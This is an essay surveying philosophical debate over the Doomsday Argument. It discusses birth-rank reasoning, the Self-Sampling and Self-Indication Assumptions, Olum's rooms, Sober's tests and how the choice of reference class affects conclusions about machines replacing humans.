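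In Thomas's example, there is a 50% chance that humanity will end after 100 billion people and a 50% chance that it will reach 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. The urn calculation multiplies the odds of the smaller total by one million. Thomas replies that the Principal Principle is meant for people in ordinary circumstances, who know who and when they are. He therefore applies it to anyone whose evidence picks out exactly one person at one time, whichever way things turn out. Given some simplifying assumptions about lifespans, knowing that you are the 70 billionth human is evidence of this kind, because there will have been one such person whether humanity ends early or late. He concludes that your credence in each outcome should still be 50% after you learn your rank.

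It follows that, before learning your rank, you should have given odds of a million to one in favour of the long future, despite knowing that its chance was 50%. Thomas admits that such confidence looks ridiculous, but he thinks the position of someone with essentially no idea who or when they are is ridiculous too, and that surprising results about it should not worry us much.

In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) had taken the opposite view. Joe, who is alone in the cosmos, builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. Unless it outputs a zero, a second machine will make 10,000 clones of him. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, Joe should be about 99.9% confident of a zero. Bostrom says that this confidence does not violate the Principal Principle, because Joe's knowledge of his own position among observers is inadmissible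 evidence.

That makes Joe's opinion consistent, but the only reason to call his position as first observer inadmissible is the Self-Sampling Assumption, whose consequences are in dispute. Seeing a coin land tails is different, because you could not have seen it if the coin had landed heads, whereas Joe would have been the first observer whatever the device did. Bostrom himself calls the result deeply counterintuitive and suggests we may need a version of the assumption that avoids it.

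His UN++ case is closer to practical policy. In 2100 an all-powerful world government learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements, each with a 90% chance of occurring. It resolves that for every burst that occurs, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever live. If there is one possible burst and the planned increase is a thousandfold, taking birth rank into account cuts the odds of the burst from 9:1 to 9:1,000, so its probability drops from 90% to under 1%. The government therefore seems able to prevent a gamma-ray burst by planning to increase the population if one occurs.

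Bostrom denies that it would have any such power. The decision would indicate that the bursts were not coming, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. He adds that we have little reason to expect anyone to carry out such a plan. Even so, under decision theories that judge acts by what they indicate as well as what they cause, the government should go ahead if the bursts were harmful enough.

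His reply removes the appearance of magic but not the change of credence, which is what Northcott objects to. The astronomers' 90% estimate still falls below 1% because of a building programme. The reasoning also works in reverse, so if humanity resolved to colonise the galaxy if Northcott's asteroid missed, it would have to become more confident that the asteroid would hit. This is uncomfortable for Leslie, who wanted us to improve our chances of colonisation. If Thomas is right, neither plan should change our credence so long as the chances are known, because people alive at the time have the same birth ranks whatever happens next.

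Thomas's view has its own difficulty with very large universes. Suppose the long future would contain a million distant, exact duplicates of us and our surroundings. Your evidence would then fit a million people if that future came about and only one if it did not, and Thomas accepts that you should be extremely confident of the long future. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, arrive at a similar rule while asking how to test cosmological theories. They weight the probability of each possible universe by how many observers it contains, at particular instants, who have exactly your beliefs about yourself and your surroundings. Their rule also leaves the 50% in Thomas's original example unchanged, provided that each future contains equally many such observers. If the long future contained a million duplicates, you should again be extremely confident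 of it under their rule.

For most of Leslie's dangers, however, nobody knows the chance. Thomas's argument does not settle these cases, but he suggests that when people judge two hypotheses equally likely, they normally take for granted that they know who and when they are. If their judgement already allows for that knowledge, birth rank gives them no reason to revise it. Leslie knew that he was living in the 1990s when he estimated the risk at 5%. A defender could reply that he had used the date only to find out which dangers existed, and had not yet considered how improbable it would be to live so early in a very long human history. That reply works only if it makes sense to assign a probability to his having lived when he did.

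## Whether birth rank can revise the estimate at all

Evidence about weapons, diseases and the climate supports Leslie's 5%, but it has no bearing on the multiplier of 1,000, which comes entirely from treating ourselves as random members of the human race. A critic can therefore share Leslie's worries about the dangers and still refuse to revise the estimate. In *Doom soon?* (1997), a review of Leslie's book, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö took roughly this view. He sympathised with the book's main thrust but found the Doomsday Argument unconvincing. Other critics have tried to say exactly where the argument goes wrong.

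### Greenberg's two conditions

In his London Review of Books review, Greenberg asks when drawing a low number from an urn favours the smaller total. Suppose the urn contains either 10 or 100 numbered balls, and you draw number 3. One condition is that every ball had an equal chance of selection. If balls 11 to 100 are so heavy that they sink out of reach, you were as likely to draw number 3 from an urn of 100 as from an urn of 10, so the draw favours neither total.

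The other condition is that your ball would have been in the urn on either hypothesis. Suppose a ten-ball urn could contain any ten of the numbers from 1 to 100. Number 3 has a one in ten chance of being in the urn and, if it is there, a one in ten chance of being drawn, so the overall chance of drawing it is one in a hundred. The chance is the same if the urn contains all 100 balls.

Greenberg argues that the two conditions cannot both hold. If you could have had any birth rank, you might have been any of the 200 trillion people of Doom Delayed. At most one in 1,000 of them would have existed under Doom Soon, so you were not guaranteed to exist under Doom Soon. But if the first 200 billion people would be the same on both hypotheses, you were bound to have your actual rank, and that rank is equally probable on both.

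Leslie answered that the only relevant probability is that of finding yourself in the twentieth century given that you were born at all. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, Leslie added that a vast future population would make us "exceptionally early" even if we could not have been born later. Greenberg replied that, in that case, calling it unlikely that we are exceptionally early just means that a vast future population is unlikely, which is the point in dispute. He also showed that the urn calculation does not depend on being early. If an urn contains either 20 or 40 names and yours comes out twentieth, the odds that it contains 20 double, even though twentieth is in the middle of 40.

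Bostrom denies that the Self-Sampling Assumption requires anyone to have had a chance of being born in another century. It only specifies what credence to give each birth rank if we don't know our own, and people can be ignorant of when they live. This avoids the puzzle about who you might have been, but it doesn't show that a sceptic must adopt those credences. Bostrom says in *The Doomsday Argument* that showing this would require describing a situation in which the sceptic knew all about the dangers but had no idea of their birth rank. He could not find a suitable one, and called this a loose end to which sceptics "may gladly cling".

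Greenberg also objects that the argument would raise the estimate whenever anyone made it, because each generation counts "soon" from its own time and so nobody could discover that their position favoured a long future. Bostrom replies that the hypotheses should specify the total number of humans who will ever live, such as 200 billion or 200 trillion. Somebody with a birth rank of 300 billion would then know that Doom Soon was false.

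That is a good answer to the charge that the test is rigged. Everyone for whom Doom Soon remains possible must still raise its probability, and later generations can choose a larger total and start again, but urns work in the same way, since every ball from 1 to 10 favours the ten-ball urn. However, fixed totals give us no reason to think of our birth rank as a random draw.

A related objection, from a list of rebuttals in Scientific American, is that a prehistoric philosopher using this kind of reasoning would have underestimated our future by thousands of years. Bostrom accepts that some people would go wrong, but if everybody guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% are right. Any method of inference misleads people whose evidence is unusual. Brewer and colleagues compare those who go wrong to people born in Monaco, who could reasonably infer, if they knew nothing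 else about national populations, that Monaco probably had more people than the United States.

### What the two batches support

Leslie imagines a batch of three people of one sex and a batch of five thousand of the other. If everyone bets that the larger batch was of their own sex, nearly everyone wins. Leslie intends this to show that people born centuries apart can treat themselves as random members of one group.

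The example works for its own case, but both batches exist whichever of them is female, whereas most of the people of Doom Delayed may never exist. Another example, in Leslie's magazine article, supposes that 100,000 technological civilisations will arise in the universe. If all their members believed that they lived in the earliest, only about one in 100,000 would be right. That is a good reason not to assume that ours is the first, but here too all the civilisations are real.

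In Olum's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom's reasoning makes heads 99% probable, but Olum thinks the probability is 50%. If God had created both groups, all three would agree that you were equally likely to be in either group.

Counting winning bets supported Leslie's reasoning about the batches, but it works against him here. Every toss puts ten people in the first ten rooms, so over many tosses the people in those rooms who bet on heads win only half the time. Leslie accepted this and, as Olum quotes him, held that in such cases we must reject the intuition that probabilities should follow the bets that would win most over endless repetitions. This is a serious concession, because Leslie so often defends his reasoning by counting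 winners.

### The cancellation

Olum's answer of 50% follows from the Self-Indication Assumption, under which your existence makes hypotheses with more observers more probable. According to Bostrom, the philosopher Dennis Dieks first used something like this assumption against the Doomsday Argument in 1992, and Kopf, Krtous and Page showed two years later that its effect exactly cancels the argument's shift towards early extinction.

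Take Leslie's prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Doom Delayed has 1,000 times as many people, so your existence divides the odds of Doom Soon by 1,000. They fall to 1 to 19,000, a probability of about 0.005%. Your birth rank then multiplies them by 1,000:

1/19 × 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1/19

The estimate is again 5%, as it would be with any other pair of totals. The same arithmetic applies to Greenberg's second urn, where a ball was less likely to be in the smaller collection but easier to draw if it was there.

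Olum defends the assumption by comparing two experiments. In the first, the experimenter tosses a coin and draws subjects at random from a huge pool, ten for heads or a thousand for tails. If you are among them, tails is 99% probable, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings it back to 50%. In the second, she guarantees you a place whatever the coin does. Your presence is then no evidence about the coin, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 99% probable. The Doomsday Argument needs such a guarantee, but the experimenter can give it to at most ten people, so on tails at least 990 of the thousand subjects had no guarantee.

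Bostrom rejects the comparison with being chosen from a pool by an experimenter, because you could have learned that you were not chosen but could never have learned that you did not exist. His best-known objection to the Self-Indication Assumption is the Presumptuous Philosopher. In this story, physicists have narrowed the options to two theories of the universe, equally well supported by the evidence, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. The assumption would even make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, provided we had initially given that any probability above zero.

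Leslie objects to the Self-Indication Assumption with an example from astronomy. A theory proposed by Marochnik implies that planets form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, and our sun is close to that distance. Leslie thinks this obviously supports the theory. Yet a rival theory with planets everywhere puts just as many observers where we are, so under the Self-Indication Assumption we should have no preference for Marochnik's. Olum replies that discovering the sun's position does help Marochnik's theory. Before the discovery, the rival's larger population made it far more probable, and afterwards the two are equally probable. He admits that it is counterintuitive not to prefer a theory that has made a correct prediction.

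Olum also accepts that the presumptuous philosopher is right if the two theories were equally probable before anyone counted observers. But he suggests that a theory might deserve less credence in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. You would not give a dollar to a stranger who promised you ten million tomorrow, which implies that you think the chance of payment is below one in ten million. A similar penalty would cancel the advantage that the philosopher gives the larger theory. However, Olum would have to exempt hypotheses about humanity's future from the penalty. If Doom Delayed also lost credence in proportion to its population, the probability of Doom Soon would rise from 5% to 98% after all.

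In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) tries to keep the cancellation without the Presumptuous Philosopher's absurd confidence. The Philosopher knows that exactly one observer is at this place and time on either theory. A random observer is a trillion times less likely to be that one in the larger universe, which cancels the boost to the larger universe. In the human case, your location likewise cancels the boost to Doom Delayed. Your birth rank then adds nothing, because anyone whose location would be occupied on either hypothesis already knows that they are among the early humans. Bradley Monton had proposed a similar reply to the Presumptuous Philosopher. In a note in the *Preprint archive* on his website, Bostrom objects that everybody comes from some region, so Monton's reasoning would give everybody grounds to favour the smaller universe, whatever they observed.

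Mogensen then builds a new doomsday argument from our importance. We seem to live in the dangerous period when humanity can first destroy itself or spread to other planets, so we may have unusual influence over its future. Ten billion people with such influence would be one in ten of all humans if the total were 100 billion, and one in 10,000 if it were 100 trillion. With a 5% prior for doom, the probability of doom again rises to 98%. Mogensen is inclined to avoid this conclusion by doubting that we can do much about the risk, an answer Leslie would be unlikely to welcome. But it is doubtful that our importance is separate evidence from our location, since both place us among the same early people, who exist on either hypothesis.

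The disagreement has continued into 2026. Brewer and colleagues multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability that this person is the one selected from all observers. Your memories include your birth rank, so you could occupy only one position in history, and a longer future does not give you more chances to exist. The selection step still contributes 1/N, which leaves the multiplier at 1,000. They include that step because your existence alone could otherwise make you 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one in every thousand suitable planets. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo published a rule in the same year that has no selection step, so it can leave the prior unchanged.

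In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) forecasts a global catastrophic risk of 0.2% a year over the coming century under either assumption. That adds up to about 18% by the century's end.

### Other civilisations

The prior can also stay unchanged without the Self-Indication Assumption if there are other civilisations and we know how long they last. Bostrom imagines a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion. Nearly everyone lives in a large one, which multiplies the odds that yours is large by 1,000 before you consider your birth rank. Learning that you are among the first 200 billion people in your civilisation then divides those odds by 1,000, returning them to their original value. Leslie disputes this, and Bostrom suspects that he does so because of his views about whom we should count.

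If we know that other civilisations exist but not what proportion are short-lived, our birth rank suggests that short-lived ones are more common than we had thought. The revision then depends on how uncertain we were about that proportion, as it does when we are uncertain about the chance of doom. Joshua Knobe, Olum and Alexander Vilenkin reached a similar conclusion in a 2006 paper. They found that in an infinite universe the argument applies only to dangers that change the average lifetime of all civilisations, not to those that threaten ours alone.

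### Sober's tests

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks observation can refute the sampling assumption. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, he reports that Leslie had already considered the complaint that no deity pulled our souls from an urn. Leslie answered that we use urns to reason about all sorts of things. For example, if Jim has had twenty car accidents and Mike none, though they drive equally often in the same city, we can ask how likely we would be to draw Jim's name twenty times in a row from an urn containing both names. Sober replies that drivers have real tendencies to crash, but nothing has a tendency to assign people their dates of birth.

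Brewer and colleagues see no need for such a mechanism. In the Monty Hall problem, where a prize is behind one of three doors, we can give each door a probability of one in three without believing that anyone placed the prize at random. This is a fair reply, but it means the multiplier reflects our ignorance rather than something we have found out about the world.

Sober then tests the assumptions on other cases. Gott's rule implies that one in forty repressive regimes that have lasted 50 years will last more than another 1,950, and Sober thinks the true figure is far lower. The rule also implies that older species will probably outlast younger ones, but the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that the age of a genus or family made no difference to its risk of extinction. Broadway shows fit the rule better. Of the 44 running when Gott's paper appeared in 1993, 38 had closed by the start of 2002,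 and the points their runs had reached when the paper appeared were spread fairly evenly between opening and closing.

To assess Leslie's version, Sober considers the organisations he has joined, from the American Numismatic Association in childhood to the American Philosophical Association as an adult. If several organisations are equally old and all still exist, he says, Leslie's assumption predicts that those he joined earliest will tend to close first. He collected no data, but he thinks there is obviously no such pattern, nor a similar one for the cities he has visited or the magazines he has read.

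This test fails because the prediction does not follow from Leslie's assumption. Suppose two clubs are both 50 years old, and you joined one in its tenth year and the other in its fortieth. If you joined each at a random point in its life, the chance of joining in any particular year is 1 in 60 for a club that lasts 60 years and 1 in 600 for one that lasts 600. Joining in the tenth year therefore favours a short life as much as joining in the fortieth, so you have no reason to expect either club to close first. The multiplier for Doom Soon is likewise the same for every birth rank up to 200 billion. Sober's objection that no process assigns birth dates does not depend on the test.

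### Who counts as one of us

Anyone who treats themselves as a random draw must also choose the group they are drawn from, called the reference class. This choice affects what the argument implies about machines. Leslie listed the replacement of humans by computers among the dangers, partly because he doubted that computers would ever be conscious. Replacement is a form of doom if the reference class contains only humans, but not if it also includes thinking machines, because the class would then continue long after humans were gone.

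Suppose that we give a 5% probability to everything ending after 200 billion humans, 5% to machines replacing us at that point and bringing the total to 200 trillion minds, and 90% to 200 trillion humans. Birth rank changes these figures as follows:

| Future | Prior | Only humans count | Machines count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything ends early | 5% | 49.6% | 98.1% |
| Machines replace us early | 5% | 49.6% | 0.1% |
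| Humans continue | 90% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The probability that the human race ends early is about 98% or 99% whichever reference class is chosen. But the choice changes the odds that machines will succeed humans, which are almost even with one class and a thousand to one against with the other.

*The Doomsday Argument* quotes Leslie as saying that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on" the choice. He thought the next few centuries would be heavily populated if we avoided disaster, and he saw little chance that people would transfer human thought to machines and call them human within that time. Bostrom answered that many specialists expected machines with human-level thought in the first half of the twenty-first century.

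Leslie also held that we may define the class to suit our question. We could include three-armed descendants if we wanted to know about them, or leave them out if we were interested only in two-armed humans. Bostrom objects that if your class were everyone born on the same day as you or later, you would have to expect doom quite soon. Leslie had already answered this kind of objection with a suggestion from Carter that no frightening conclusion follows, because the prior probability of the race ending in the very week you were born is tiny.

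Bostrom answers in *The Doomsday Argument* that one prior still gives different results for different classes. He uses the example of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA, assuming that this class will die out exactly when humanity does. Suppose you give a 25% probability to extinction by 2100. If the total number of humans would then be 70 billion, and otherwise 140 billion, the multiplier is 2 and the posterior is 40%. If 10 billion people would have known about DNA by 2100, and all 70 billion later people would know too, the multiplier is 8 and the posterior is 73%. Both calculations concern the same event and use the same evidence about the dangers, so no adjustment of the prior can make both answers right.

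The choice of class troubles Mogensen less, because all reasoning from frequencies requires one. Brewer and colleagues go further and call the problem merely apparent, provided that the class is large enough for the question. Widening it from our species to the whole genus *Homo* changes the calculation only by the fraction of the genus that belongs to our species. But that fraction drops out only if it is the same on every hypothesis, and the human share of all minds differs between a future of humans and a future of machines. On their advice, a question about machines needs a class that includes machines. But if Leslie was right that computers may never be conscious, they have no obvious place in a class of observers, and the argument makes it much more probable that they will replace us.
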